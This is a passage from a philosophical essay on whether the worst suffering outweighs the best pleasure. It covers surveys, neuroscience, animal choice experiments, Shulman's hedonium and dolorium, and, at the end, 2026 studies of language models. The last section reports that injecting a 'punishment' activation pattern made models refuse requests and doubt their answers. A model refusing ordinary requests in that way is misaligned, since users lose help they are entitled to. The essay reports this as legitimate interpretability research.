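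Some people might refuse because it seems unfair for one mind to suffer while others enjoy themselves. Tomasik guesses that more people would press the button if it created one person who alternated between one hour of torture and two hours of bliss. Caviola and colleagues' results suggest otherwise. They asked half their participants about the share of happy people and the other half about the share of happy time in each person's life, and the answers hardly differed (76 and 75 per cent with extreme feelings, 62 and 60 per cent with matched mild ones).

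The philosopher Toby Ord objects to giving suffering more weight than the sufferer does. In a passage Tomasik quotes, he compares this to saying that mushrooms are bad for other people because he dislikes them. He says we should use "their scales", not our own. Tomasik asks which of a person's scales we should use, since their choices and reports change completely between calm and agony.

In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), Ord develops the objection with everyday trades, such as sprinting for a bus to reach the theatre on time. Suppose everyone in a town wants to accept 5 units of suffering for 10 units of happiness, measured by their effect on each person's own well-being. Each person gains 5 units overall. If suffering counts ten times as much morally, the same trade is worth 10 − 50 = −40 per person, so morality would require stopping something that benefits everyone and harms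 no one. The participants who accepted that an hour of happiness cancels out an hour of unhappiness, but still wanted more happiness, took a mild form of the position Ord attacks.

In *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being*, Woodard distinguishes two asymmetries that this dispute can confuse. Equal amounts of good and bad might count unequally in how well a life goes for the person living it, or they might count equally for that person but unequally in morality. Ord's example is a serious problem for the second asymmetry but not the first, because someone for whom agony is a hundred times as bad as bliss is good will already require a hundred times as much bliss as agony in exchange.

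Ord also argues against the view that some suffering is too bad for any happiness to outweigh. He considers a long series of pains from a pinprick to extreme agony, each barely distinguishable from the next. If no step makes a pain more than twice as bad, 100 steps make it at most 2¹⁰⁰ times as bad, which is huge but finite. So either enough happiness can outweigh agony, or some tiny increase in pain makes it infinitely worse. Tomasik replies that the natural place for this jump is where a person would withdraw consent, pressing "stop" instead of "continue". But the point at which someone gives in can depend on tiredness or courage, and it would be odd if those made the pain itself infinitely worse.

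### Whether anything is better than being undisturbed

If the Epicureans are right that pleasure reaches its limit when all pain is absent, these surveys measure something different. Tranquilism, which Lukas Gloor set out in 2017, is a similar view. On such views, ten happy years are not a gain that could offset a day of torture. The Center on Long-Term Risk explains that, on Buddhist theories of value, years still troubled by a desire to change something are less good than perfect tranquillity or not existing. Knutsson holds that positive welfare does not exist, so it can never make up for suffering.

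Tranquilism is equally hard to refute and to support with people's choices. Ord describes a person in a utopia who pricks her thumb on a thorn and finds that the scent of the rose outweighs the pain. Everyday trades like this seem to contradict tranquilism, but a tranquilist can answer that she wanted to smell the rose, and that the scent relieved the wanting. To test that answer, one would need a pleasure for which a perfectly contented person would accept a pinprick, but if she accepted, a tranquilist could always say that she was not perfectly contented.

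Introspective reports about pleasure conflict. In a Center for Reducing Suffering essay that discusses the evolutionary objection, Magnus Vinding cites the meditator Roger Thisdell, who has experienced the jhanas, MDMA and other unusually blissful states and still concludes that pleasure "as a positive" does not exist. But Dostoevsky described the ecstasy before his seizures as a happiness beyond anything in normal life, which sounds like more than the absence of disturbance.

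### Whether evolution has skewed the intuition

Critics say the fitness-loss argument shows a bias in suffering-focused views, which prioritize reducing suffering over creating happiness. If our worst pains are stronger than our best pleasures, people who try to imagine bliss as intense as torture will imagine something too weak. Tomasik largely agrees. He thinks his own priority for suffering very likely comes from this bias, and that he might have valued pleasure more if he had lived in a world of moderate pains and overwhelming pleasures. He does not think this is a reason to change his values, since any other values he might have held would also have had causes.

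Vinding thinks the charge can be answered. He quotes Anthony DiGiovanni, who reports that even when he compares experiences of equal intensity, he does not see how happiness could compete with suffering for moral priority. DiGiovanni reports the same intuition when the happiness is clearly more intense. If his report is accurate, the intuition is not simply a mistaken belief that the suffering is more intense.

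The experiment with matched mild feelings partly supports his view, since the average participant still gave suffering more weight than happiness. But more than a third of participants gave it little or no extra weight, and the average ratio was only about one and a half to one, far from a priority that no amount of happiness could outweigh. Evolution may also affect these answers even when the intensities are matched, because selection could have given people a habit of putting pain first that persists when they believe the pleasure is just as strong.

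Vinding also argues that inexperience could distort people's judgments of both pleasure and suffering. Most people have felt neither the greatest possible pleasure nor the worst possible suffering, and it is unclear which they have come closer to. The ice-water experiments strengthen this reply because they suggest that comfortable people underestimate how bad suffering is.

His other reply is that evolution has also biased people in favour of existence. He cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who argues that we will do almost anything to prolong our lives because natural selection has built this goal into us. People with this bias would want to believe that happiness can make up for suffering, because that belief makes life seem worth continuing.

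This bias probably affects some of the surveys more than others. The genie offered extra years of life, so a drive to stay alive should have made people more willing to burn, yet almost half refused. The bias could also explain why 69 people preferred certain damnation to oblivion, and it would make people more reluctant to rate an illness as worse than death. It matters much less in the trade of five minutes of agony for five minutes of bliss, because the person survives either way. A bias towards existence would not offset a bias towards avoiding pain in that case, so the critics' charge mostly still applies.

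## Evidence from brains and from other animals

When people answer questions about imagined trades between pleasure and suffering, their answers depend on both how intense a feeling is and how much weight they give it. A brain measurement might separate the two. Animal experiments help in a different way, because a rat's choices don't depend on moral views about suffering.

### Where pain and pleasure arise

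In *Pain and Pleasure*, Leknes and Tracey treat feelings as a single continuum from extremely unpleasant to extremely pleasant. Brain scans seem to fit this view. *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare* (Shriver, 2014) reports that an earlier review by Leknes and Tracey lists sixteen regions that become active during both pain and pleasure.

But scans can't distinguish cells that excite their neighbours from cells that inhibit them, and they don't show whether a region produces a feeling or only responds to it. To find out whether a region produces a feeling, researchers damage or stimulate it and see what changes.

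Evidence from patients and rats suggests that the brain produces the unpleasantness of a pain partly separately from the sense of where it is and how strong it is. Some patients with damage to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the midline of the brain, say that they still feel pain but that it no longer bothers them. When Johansen and Fields injected rats with a chemical that excites this region, the rats avoided the place where they got the injection, although nothing there had hurt them. A chemical that inhibits the region made rats stop avoiding a place where they had been hurt.

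Researchers gauge pleasure from facial reactions. Rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes, much as newborn babies do. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, describe "hotspots" where opioids, chemicals such as morphine, can double the number of these "liking" reactions to sugar. Each hotspot is about a cubic millimetre in a rat's brain. One makes up a tenth of the nucleus accumbens, a structure deep in the front of the brain, and another is in the neighbouring ventral pallidum. The same opioids halve the reactions when researchers inject them into a "coldspot" further back in the nucleus accumbens.

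Pain and pleasure therefore share regions but depend on partly different sites. These sites could have different maximum outputs, so the most intense pain could be stronger or weaker than the most intense pleasure. The experiments don't measure those maximums, since a rat that licks its lips twice as often isn't necessarily feeling twice as much pleasure.

### Wanting and liking

Berridge and Kringelbach distinguish liking a reward from wanting it. Dopamine seems to drive wanting rather than liking. Rats with only about 1 per cent of their normal dopamine lick their lips at sugar as usual. People with Parkinson's disease, who also lose dopamine, give sweet tastes normal ratings. Some patients who take drugs that mimic dopamine start to gamble or shop compulsively, typically without reporting intense pleasure.

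The same distinction casts doubt on whether "pleasure electrodes" cause pleasure. In the 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would work to stimulate certain parts of their own brains, and hungry rats often ignored food to do so. But when Berridge and Valenstein stimulated one of these areas, rats ate at least four times as much as normal without showing any more signs of liking sugar, and if anything they gaped as though it were bitter.

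How hard an animal works for something is therefore a poor measure of how much the animal enjoys it. Olds's rats may have felt an overwhelming urge to press the lever rather than overwhelming pleasure.

### Whether pain is easier to trigger than pleasure

Some findings suggest that pleasure is easily disrupted. The hotspots in the nucleus accumbens and ventral pallidum depend on each other, since blocking opioids in either one stops the other from increasing liking. Damage to the ventral pallidum hotspot also makes rats respond to sugar with intense disgust. Berridge and Kringelbach suggest that the damage releases circuits that the ventral pallidum normally suppresses.

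Other findings show more balance between good and bad states. Injections near the front of one part of the nucleus accumbens make rats eat far more than usual. Similar injections near the back make them cry out, try to escape and kick up bedding as if facing a rattlesnake. In an ordinary laboratory, the zone where injections produce desire is almost the same size as the zone where they produce dread. The desire zone grows in a dark, quiet room with the smell and sound of other rats, and the dread zone grows under bright lights and loud rock music. Opioid injections in the hotspot can also teach a rat to prefer a place, just as injections in the anterior cingulate can teach it to avoid one.

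Even if pain were much easier to trigger than pleasure, it might not reach a higher peak. How easily a feeling is triggered is better evidence of how often it occurs than of how intense it can become. If strong pleasure needs several brain sites to act together, the most intense pleasure may be rare, and people's memories would then be a worse guide to the best pleasure than to the worst pain.

### Shriver's argument about motivation

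Shriver argues that pain and pleasure are different kinds of experience. He starts from evidence of negativity bias, including a study in which people recorded their feelings for 56 days while outside raters judged how good or bad the events in their lives were. On days when good and bad events were about even, people reported more bad feeling than good.

The philosopher James Griffin had already suggested an answer to evidence like this. If one unit of pain seems to outweigh three units of pleasure, perhaps the units are wrong, and what looked like three units of pleasure was only one. Shriver replies that pain and pleasure also differ in how they relate to desire, and that no change of units can remove this difference.

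He says that someone who is suffering necessarily wants the suffering to end, even if they want something else more, as when a prisoner endures torture to protect fellow soldiers. Pleasure has no such link to desire, since people sometimes enjoy something intensely without wanting it to continue, or badly want something that brings them little pleasure.

He supports this with several experiments:

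- People chose solutions containing small amounts of morphine over salt water, although they reported no extra pleasure from the morphine.
- Rats with damage to the brain's motivational system still made "liking" faces at sugar but no longer tried to get it.
- Rats on amphetamine pressed a lever frantically for sugar pellets that they liked no more than before.
- Monkeys with damage near the insula, a region involved in the unpleasantness of pain, could still identify pain but no longer tried to avoid it.

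Shriver concludes that wanting and pleasure can occur without each other, but that suffering and the desire to avoid it always occur together. He thinks this makes reducing suffering a more direct moral demand than increasing pleasure. In his example, no number of people enjoying slightly better cosmetics could justify making laboratory animals suffer.

The experiments don't test pleasure and suffering equally. The rats' faces gave researchers a measure of liking that didn't depend on whether the rats sought the sugar, so they could find liking without wanting, or wanting without liking. In the animal experiments on pain, avoidance was itself the main evidence of unpleasantness, so researchers would have missed a pain that felt bad but didn't cause avoidance. When researchers did have a separate measure of dislike, they found dislike without avoidance, since the rats with electrodes kept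 eating food that made them gape. Shriver could answer that those rats did want to stop but had a stronger urge to eat. Someone could equally say that every pleasure brings a desire for more, which other desires sometimes override.

The morphine and amphetamine studies also show wanting without extra pleasure, but Shriver's claim requires evidence of pleasure without wanting. For pain, the equivalent of wanting without extra pleasure is avoidance without suffering, which is common, as when a driver brakes before feeling any fear. Only one of the experiments listed above directly supports his claim about pleasure, the one in which brain-damaged rats liked sugar but did not seek it.

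Shriver concedes that later findings could undermine his account. Even if he is right, a feeling isn't intense just because it is closely linked to desire. For example, a mind's worst pain could be −30 and always come with a wish for it to end, while its best pleasure could be +90 and sometimes come with no wish for more. His argument is therefore about the importance of suffering, not about peak asymmetry.

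### Rats that weigh food against shocks

A more direct approach is to make animals choose between pain and reward. *Nonhuman gamblers* (Paglieri, Addessi and colleagues, 2014) describes a task in which rats choose between a small, safe amount of food and a larger amount that may come with an electric shock to the feet.

Suppose the safe lever gives one pellet and the risky lever gives three. If a rat uses both equally when the risky lever has a 25 per cent chance of giving a shock, it treats the shock as eight times as bad as a pellet is good, because a quarter of eight equals the two extra pellets. A hungrier rat might use both equally when the chance is 50 per cent, which would make the shock only four times as bad as a pellet is good. Yet the shock might hurt both rats equally. The ratio depends on hunger and wanting as well as on pain, and a food pellet is unlikely to be a rat's greatest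 pleasure.

Rats don't always choose cautiously. In another task, they choose between a small, certain reward and a large one that often fails to arrive. If the large reward is five times as big, it is the better choice only if it arrives more than 20 per cent of the time. Paglieri and colleagues report that rodents often keep choosing the large reward when the odds are too low. If a missing reward counts as a loss, these rats seem to tolerate losses. One possible reason is that a light that comes on with the food becomes rewarding in itself.

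### Loss aversion in capuchin monkeys

Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006), in *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?*, tested whether monkeys share human loss aversion. They taught capuchins to trade metal tokens for apple. Each trader showed the monkey one or two pieces, and some traders then added or removed a piece before handing over the food. Five monkeys chose between pairs of traders:

| Trader who showed one piece | Trader who showed two pieces | Share of trades with the trader who showed one |
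|---|---|---|
| Always gave one | Gave one or two, with equal chances | 13% |
| Gave one or two, with equal chances | Gave one or two, with equal chances | 71% |
| Always gave one | Always gave one | 79% |

In the middle row, both traders gave the same amount on average, but one offered a half chance of a bonus and the other a half chance of a loss. In the bottom row, one gave what he showed and the other always took a piece away. Let L be the effect of a certain loss on the monkeys' choices and G the effect of a certain gain. Chen and colleagues reason that since the preference was stronger in the bottom row,

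L > ½L + ½G, and therefore L > G.

If these effects are proportional to how far each share exceeds 50 per cent, L is 29 and ½L + ½G is 21. That makes G 13, so a loss counts 2.2 times as much as a gain, which is close to many estimates for humans. But this ratio is very sensitive to small changes in the shares, and would have been only 1.5 if the share in the bottom row had been 75 per cent instead of 79. The difference between 71 and 79 per cent was statistically significant for the five monkeys together, but not for any one of them. By the time the monkeys faced the choice in the bottom row, they had also had more practice at favouring the trader who showed one piece.

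Silberberg, Roma and colleagues (2008) proposed that the monkeys disliked waiting, not losing, and the results of their three experiments with monkeys and humans fit this explanation. Taking a piece of apple away takes time, and in the bottom row only one trader had to do it. Delay is a less obvious explanation for the middle row, where both traders changed the amount half the time. But the argument for loss aversion depends on the preference being stronger in the bottom row, so a delay that affected only that row could be enough to undermine the argument.

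Other animal studies have looked for a different pattern, in which people avoid risk when choosing between gains but accept it when choosing between losses. Paglieri and colleagues report that capuchins showed this pattern but that adult humans given the same procedure did not, perhaps because they found it boring or embarrassing. *An asymmetry of treatment between lotteries involving gains and losses* reports the pattern in two rhesus monkeys, and *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* describes a similar result in starlings. The evidence is less clear for chimpanzees and bonobos. Kanngiesser and Woike (2016) re-examined data on these apes in *Framing the debate on human like framing effects* and found that the apes' choices did not differ significantly from chance for either gains or losses.

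This pattern can occur without loss aversion. The rhesus monkeys chose between one token for certain and a 50% chance of two. If two tokens are worth only 1.4 times as much as one, the certain token is worth 1 and the gamble 0.7, so a monkey would take the certain token. When the tokens are losses, the values become −1 and −0.7, so it would gamble. Doubling the weight of every loss would change neither choice.

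Humans and capuchins last shared an ancestor about 40 million years ago. If both inherited loss aversion from it, the bias is at least that old, which would support an evolutionary explanation. But the monkeys' choices about pieces of apple don't show how their worst suffering compares with their best pleasure.

### Whether hedonic ranges differ between species

Rethink Priorities' *Differences in the intensity of valenced experience across species* reviews what might make some animals' feelings more intense than others'. It distinguishes the feelings an animal could have from those that are common in its species. For example, a chicken might be capable of feelings from −100 to +100 but normally stay between −10 and +10. Peak asymmetry is about the wider range, but most behavioural studies cover the narrower one.

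The review concludes that humans and other mammals probably have roughly similar hedonic ranges, because their emotional systems are alike. It also argues that no species is likely to have only extremely faint feelings, which would motivate it poorly, or only extremely strong ones, which would distract it. One objection is that an animal would make the same choices if all its feelings were fainter. Rethink Priorities replies that intensity and motivation normally go together, and that anyone who claims they are separate needs to explain how evolution separated them.

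Two species with equally wide ranges can still differ in peak asymmetry. A range from −90 to +90 is as wide as one from −150 to +30, but only in the second is the worst feeling stronger than the best.

Two hypotheses in the review do concern pain alone. Predators prefer injured prey, so selection favours prey animals that don't show pain, whether because they hide it or because they feel less of it. In highly social animals, visible distress brings help, and Finlay and Syal argue that this is why humans have come to find some situations painful that other primates don't. If both hypotheses are right and pleasure doesn't change to match, peak asymmetry could be large in humans and small or absent in some prey species, and surveys of human suffering would be a poor guide to other animals.

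### What a neural measure would have to do

A brain measure could test peak asymmetry only if it tracked the feeling itself, read zero when the feeling was neutral, and used the same unit for pain and pleasure.

Berridge and Kringelbach think the best way to test whether brain activity tracks pleasure is to see if it changes when the pleasure changes but the stimulus stays the same. Activity in part of the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, passes this test because it falls as people eat their fill of a food and enjoy it less.

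The intensity of a pain can differ from its unpleasantness. In *Gamma Band Oscillations Reflect Sensory and Affective Dimensions of Pain*, volunteers rated the unpleasantness of a pain at 36.6 on average after seeing unpleasant pictures and 29.7 after pleasant ones, but rated its intensity at about 31 in both cases. *Pain and the emotional brain* reports that activity in the cortex is more closely related to unpleasantness than to intensity. Rethink Priorities considers gamma oscillations, a fast rhythm in the brain's electrical activity, a promising lead because they may track the intensity of pain in humans and other mammals. But a measure of pain alone cannot show how good pleasure can feel.

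The zero point between suffering and pleasure is also hard to find. In *The importance of context*, Leknes, Berna and colleagues (2013) gave 16 volunteers moderate pain, and the volunteers rated it as pleasant when the alternative was intense pain. If those ratings are accurate, a good measure should cross zero in this experiment. If it didn't, researchers would have to decide whether the measure was wrong or the volunteers had mistaken relief at avoiding something worse for enjoyment of the pain.

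Brain studies are further from establishing a common unit for good and bad feelings. *Identifying the Representational Structure of Affect Using fMRI* found only one region, the superior parietal lobule, whose activity changed steadily along the whole scale from unpleasant to pleasant. Because this region also helps people represent numbers on a line, it may have been tracking positions on a scale instead of feelings. *Expected Valence Predicts Choice in a Recurrent Decision Task* describes a meta-analysis that favoured a flexible set of regions serving both good and bad feelings over a single system running from bad to good or a separate system for each. Some of that shared activity might reflect arousal instead of valence. Petre, Kragel and colleagues (2022), in *A multistudy analysis reveals that evoked pain intensity representation is distributed across brain systems*, found that even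 the intensity of pain alone is represented across many parts of the brain rather than in a single place.

Suppose one circuit's activity rises by 80 units in a person's worst pain, and another's rises by 40 units in their best pleasure. The pain is twice as intense only if a unit of activity produces the same amount of feeling in both circuits. Researchers can check this against people's ratings, but then any errors in the ratings carry over to the measure, as in Lee and colleagues' study of pain and chocolate.

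Measures of cortical activity may also miss some feelings entirely. Berridge and Kringelbach describe children born with almost no cortex who smile, giggle and cry in response to the people around them. If these children feel what they seem to, such measures would not detect their happiness or distress.

Researchers could measure brain activity during much stronger feelings without causing any pain, by scanning patients during cluster headaches and meditators during the jhanas. They would still need a common scale for comparing the two kinds of activity, and the most useful volunteers would be the few people who have experienced both cluster headaches and the jhanas.

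## Whether the asymmetry would hold in minds that did not evolve

All the minds in these surveys and experiments evolved. If evolution made their worst pains stronger than their best pleasures, a designed mind might not have the same imbalance. Carl Shulman makes the best-known argument for this in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), where he considers what would happen if people built machines only to feel.

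### Hedonium and dolorium

Shulman starts from the premise that life on Earth produces far less feeling than technology might. Only a tiny share of the Sun's energy goes into living things, and even less powers animals' nervous systems. Efficient computers could run copies of those nervous systems on far less energy, and programs with only the features that matter for pleasure or pain might need even less.

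He calls computing hardware that produces the most pleasure per unit of energy hedonium, and hardware that produces the most pain per unit of energy dolorium. H is the number of units of pleasure that hedonium produces per joule, and D is the number of units of pain that dolorium produces per joule. If civilisations that spread through the galaxy spent even a modest share of their energy on either, the feelings of humans and animals would hardly affect the total. The balance of pleasure over pain would be roughly

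(energy spent on hedonium × H) − (energy spent on dolorium × D).

Suppose these civilisations put three joules into hedonium for every joule they put into dolorium. If H and D are both 100, every four joules add 300 − 100 = 200 units to the balance. If H is 100 but D is 500, every four joules subtract 200.

Shulman expects by default that H = D. Pleasure and pain may both require conscious reflection and connections to memory and decision-making, but he sees no reason why one should require more than the other. He considers the evolutionary arguments irrelevant. An animal's pain helps control its behavior, so an animal with more to avoid than to approach may need more pain than pleasure. Hedonium doesn't have to find food or escape predators, so its designers can set its pleasure to the maximum.

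He is hopeful because, if H = D, the future contains more pleasure than pain as long as people make moderately more hedonium than dolorium. He thinks even weak benevolence, or some agents' selfish wish to turn themselves into hedonium, could be enough to achieve this.

### What counts as a unit

Knutsson (2017) replies that nobody can assess whether H = D without knowing what the units are. He imagines someone asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, measured in "fearons" and "pridons" per joule. An engineer could not answer without a definition of each unit, and the question might be meaningless.

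One candidate unit is the just noticeable difference, which Edgeworth used to measure pleasure. We can at least imagine an experiment that counts these steps in humans. In optimised hardware, the count would depend on what the machine had to do for a step to qualify. Knutsson suspects that building a machine to have as many steps of pain as possible might seem like cheating, because the machine could have a huge number of them without suffering severely.

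Shulman says the symmetry seems to hold if we use data such as agents' judgements and choices, or the number of "neuron-equivalents" involved. Knutsson answers that we can't compare the neurons needed for equal amounts of pleasure and pain until we know which amounts are equal. He also asks how existing choices support H = D. This is a good question, because suffering got more weight in nearly all the averages from the surveys of imagined trades. Shulman could set those surveys aside because nobody who answered them had ever felt pleasure as intense as hedonium's might be, but then people's choices don't support H = D either.

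Knutsson's objection applies equally to the claim that pain would take fewer resources to produce than pleasure, because that claim also needs a common unit for the two.

### Efficiency, intensity and the cost of design

H and D measure the most pleasure and suffering a joule can produce, so they don't show how intense either feeling can become. The most pleasure from a joule might come from many faint pleasures. Knutsson points out that H could equal D even if the worst possible pain were far more intense than the best possible pleasure.

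The two comparisons can give opposite results. Suppose that running a mind for a second takes 100 units of energy plus the square of the intensity of its feeling, so that each increase in intensity takes more energy than the last, much as Ng assumed for animals. A mind at +10 uses 200 units, or 0.05 units of pleasure per unit of energy. A mind at +1 uses 101 units and a mind at +100 uses 10,100, and both produce only about 0.01. Hedonium would therefore consist of minds at +10, even if much stronger pleasures were possible.

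Now suppose a mind in pain can be simpler and uses only 25 units of energy plus the square of the intensity. The most efficient pain is then −5, which uses 50 units and produces 0.1 units of pain per unit of energy. D is twice H, although the pain in dolorium is only half as intense as the pleasure in hedonium.

Knutsson adds that Shulman's comparison leaves out the energy needed to invent the hardware and its software. Pain-producing machines might be easier to design than pleasure-producing ones, even if both took the same energy to run. If designing dolorium took a million units of energy and designing hedonium took a billion, the difference would hardly matter to a civilisation with a trillion units. But a group with ten million units could make dolorium and not hedonium. The energy needed for design would therefore matter most to small groups, at least until someone published a design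 they could copy.

### Whether there are more ways to feel bad

In the comments on Shulman's post, the writer Gwern questioned why anyone would expect symmetry. Gwern argued that far more physical states are deadly to an animal than healthy, so perhaps far more mental states are painful than pleasant. Gwern added that stimulating nerves can easily cause horrific pain, while pleasure is hard to induce.

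Shulman replied that he had already set aside evolutionary arguments of this kind. Gwern then restated the point in terms of entropy, roughly a measure of disorder. If pain corresponds to disorder and pleasure to order, pleasure will be harder to create and maintain than pain in any mind, evolved or not.

Shulman answered that evolution linked pain to injury and malfunction because the link was useful, and that designers need not copy it. He similarly argued that a direct connection from nerves to pain is useful because an animal can detect heat or pressure at one spot on its body. Good things are harder to identify, so their connections to pleasure are less direct. An artificial mind could have a direct connection to pleasure as well.

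Counting bad states is also a poor guide to dolorium, because the worst possible state may be as hard to find as the best. Suppose a mind had ten switches, with 1,024 possible settings, of which one produced ecstasy, one produced agony and the other 1,022 were mildly unpleasant. If the switches were set at random, the mind would almost certainly feel bad, but it would be no more likely to be in agony than in ecstasy. A designer who knew both settings could reach either by flipping at most ten switches. If switches sometimes flipped by accident, keeping the mind in agony would take as many repairs as keeping it in ecstasy. Gwern's argument is therefore more a reason to worry about minds that people create carelessly, or that malfunction, than a reason to think that D exceeds H.

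Another commenter asked whether the minds would be connected to the outside world. If a mind feels great pleasure only when it correctly believes that the world is as it wants, someone has to arrange the world that way first, which could take a lot of energy. Hedonium avoids this problem because its pleasure doesn't have to be about anything real. Designers could also give minds wishes that are easy to satisfy, such as a wish for there to be at least fourteen stars (Shulman and Bostrom 2020, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*).

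### What flipping the sign would require

Tomasik looks for symmetry by breaking suffering and happiness into parts. His list includes the following:

| Component | In suffering | In happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Sensors for heat, cold or damage send alarm signals | Sight, touch or smell sends pleasant signals |
| Assessment | The brain judges the situation to be bad | The brain judges the situation to be good |
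| Learning | The animal becomes less inclined to repeat what it did | The animal becomes more inclined to repeat it |
| Body | Stress hormones rise and the heart beats faster | Other hormones rise, with other effects on the body |
| Memory | The event leaves a traumatic memory | The event leaves a joyful memory |
| Behaviour | The animal tries to escape | The animal tries to continue |
| Thought | A person thinks "This is awful!" and plans how to end it | A person thinks "This is wonderful!" and plans how to prolong it |

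Tomasik then imagines a debate between a defender of symmetry and a critic. The defender says that most of these parts can be turned from suffering into happiness by "flipping the sign". In learning, for example, the brain would strengthen a tendency instead of weakening it. The critic answers that hormones and other bodily changes don't have opposites in this sense, and that avoiding something is a different kind of impulse from seeking it. The defender doubts that bodily changes are most of what makes suffering bad, and sees "make it stop" and "make it continue" as mirror images.

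The computer scientist Marvin Minsky, whom Tomasik quotes, also found pleasure and pain very similar, since both make it hard to think about anything else, teach a lesson for the future and push most other goals aside. But if Shriver is right that suffering always comes with a wish for it to end, while pleasure can occur without a wish for more, then at least one part of suffering has no exact counterpart in pleasure.

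A further difficulty is where to put the neutral point between pain and pleasure. Tomasik describes a learning agent whose rewards range from 0 to 1. If 0.5 is neutral, a reward of 0.3 is a pain of 0.2 and a reward of 0.7 is a pleasure of 0.2. The agent would be as willing to have one of each as to have two rewards of 0.5, so the pain and pleasure cancel out. But the critic can instead put the neutral point at 1, which makes every reward below the maximum suffering, or at 0, which means the agent never suffers. The agent makes the same choices in all three cases, so we can't use them to tell which neutral point is right.

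A designer who wants to turn an agent's pain into pleasure therefore has to know where its neutral point is. Suppose the designer assumes that 0.5 is neutral and reverses the scale around it, so that a reward of 0.7 becomes 0.3. If 0.9 is actually neutral, the reversal increases the agent's pain from 0.2 to 0.6.

Asking the agent how it feels would help only if its answers were reliable. As Tomasik notes, a programmer can make a computer print that an experience is worth torture, whatever is happening inside it. A programmer could also force an agent to choose torture in exchange for some reward. Tomasik thinks such reports and choices mean something only if they reflect the processes in the table. He finds it plausible that some possible mind could truthfully report a pleasure as intense as the pain of torture. Pleasure and pain play similar roles, which is a good reason to take this possibility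 seriously but doesn't show that the two would require the same amount of energy.

### How intense designed feelings could be

Shulman and Bostrom are more direct about intensity than Shulman was in 2012. They accept that evolution may have made the pain of injury more intense than any pleasure, but argue that people could design minds with pleasures "as intensely rewarding as the worst torments are disrewarding". Hunger limits how much people enjoy food and boredom dulls repeated pleasures, but new digital minds could do without these limits. Changing human brains in the same way might require surgery or many drugs, and might destroy things people value about themselves. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest, more tentatively, that some minds might feel bliss or misery beyond anything humans can feel.

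Shulman and Bostrom also consider whether intensity has a maximum. A feeling that takes up all of a mind's attention and overrides every other concern might be as intense as a feeling can get. If so, pleasure and pain would have the same upper limit, and peak asymmetry would disappear in any mind that could reach that limit in both. However, a pain could become worse after it had taken complete control, as with the fox running from the fire. They suggest instead that a larger, "more conscious" mind could contain more maximally intense experience. That would allow more pleasure or more pain without favouring either.

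### Whether equality is the right default

In his Center for Reducing Suffering essay, Magnus Vinding says that Shulman's assumption of symmetry needs a fuller defence, because many philosophers deny that pleasure is the mirror image of suffering. He suspects that people assign positive and negative numbers to feelings partly out of habit, since they use such numbers in almost every other part of life.

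Vinding also argues that uncertainty favours asymmetry. Theories of pleasure and suffering range roughly from symmetric ones to ones like the Epicurean view, on which nothing is better than the absence of pain. Suppose someone gives a 70 per cent chance to a theory on which the best pleasure and worst suffering both reach 100, and a 30 per cent chance to the Epicurean view. That person should expect the best pleasure to average 70 and the worst suffering 100.

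This reasoning works only if theories on which pleasure can exceed pain deserve little weight. Groff and Ng's model is one reason to give them some weight, since it implies that the best enjoyment is stronger than the worst suffering in most species. The model is about evolved animals, but it shows that an imbalance in favour of pleasure is at least coherent. The number of philosophers who have defended each view is also only weak evidence about what future hardware could do.

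Vinding is right, though, that having no reason to favour either side is different from having a reason to think they are equal. Someone could think D is equally likely to be ten times H or a tenth of it. Averaging these possibilities doesn't tell them what to expect, because the average depends on the choice of units. If three joules go into hedonium for every joule that goes into dolorium, the balance averages −2.05 when H is fixed at 1 and D is either 10 or 0.1, but +14.15 when D is fixed at 1 and H is either 10 or 0.1. This makes Knutsson's demand for a definition of the units more pressing, even for people who don't claim to know whether H equals D.

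### Whether competition could bring the asymmetry back

Vinding's other argument is based on competition and doesn't depend on what designers could build. He thinks overwhelming suffering helped animals survive and reproduce, so it might also help future beings that compete with one another, however advanced their technology. If the most motivated beings win, people might even design beings that suffer as intensely as possible. He treats the past as some evidence about the future but doesn't claim that the future must resemble it.

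This argument is about minds that work and compete, not hedonium and dolorium, which don't help anyone spread. Hedonic Treader, another commenter on Shulman's post, argued that in a competitive future hedonium and dolorium would probably exist only in small quantities, because agents that spent their resources on their own pleasure would lose to agents that spent them on reproduction. People might still make dolorium as a threat. If Hedonic Treader is right, the feelings of working minds could matter more than either.

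Whether competition would favour intense suffering in those minds depends on what they could lose. Animals fear death because nobody can restore them, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that people can copy software exactly and quickly. A program with 100 running copies, for example, loses one if a computer fails, and its owner can replace that copy within minutes. If the program wins a large contract, the owner may run 900 more. The fitness-loss argument implies that this program's best pleasure should be much stronger than its worst pain, unless something could also delete every copy at once, such as its owner replacing it with a newer program.

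Competition may not affect the balance if it selects only for behaviour, since Tomasik's learning agents can behave identically whether or not they suffer. Selection would then favour suffering only if it made a program work better or use less energy. Vinding's evidence that intense suffering was useful comes from animals, whose brains had to evolve from earlier brains. Designers have more options, although they may not look for a less painful design if a painful one works.

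### Early evidence from language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may be the closest thing to designed minds that researchers can study. Nobody knows whether they feel anything, so several studies from 2026 look for "functional" pleasure and pain, meaning internal states that affect a model's behaviour in some of the ways feelings affect ours.

Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, trained models to move through a maze of emoji. One emoji brought a reward, another brought a punishment and a third was nearly neutral. They then represented the pattern of internal activity that went with each outcome as an arrow. The arrows for reward and punishment pointed in nearly opposite directions. Adding the punishment pattern during unrelated tasks made models express doubt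 about their answers, refuse requests and describe themselves more negatively, while adding the reward pattern had the opposite effects. Both patterns had these effects even in models that had never trained on the maze.

Even if flipping the sign turns bad into good, the directions of the two arrows don't show how far a model's activity can go along either one, or where the neutral point is. A mind with a range from −90 to +30 could still have perfectly opposite arrows.

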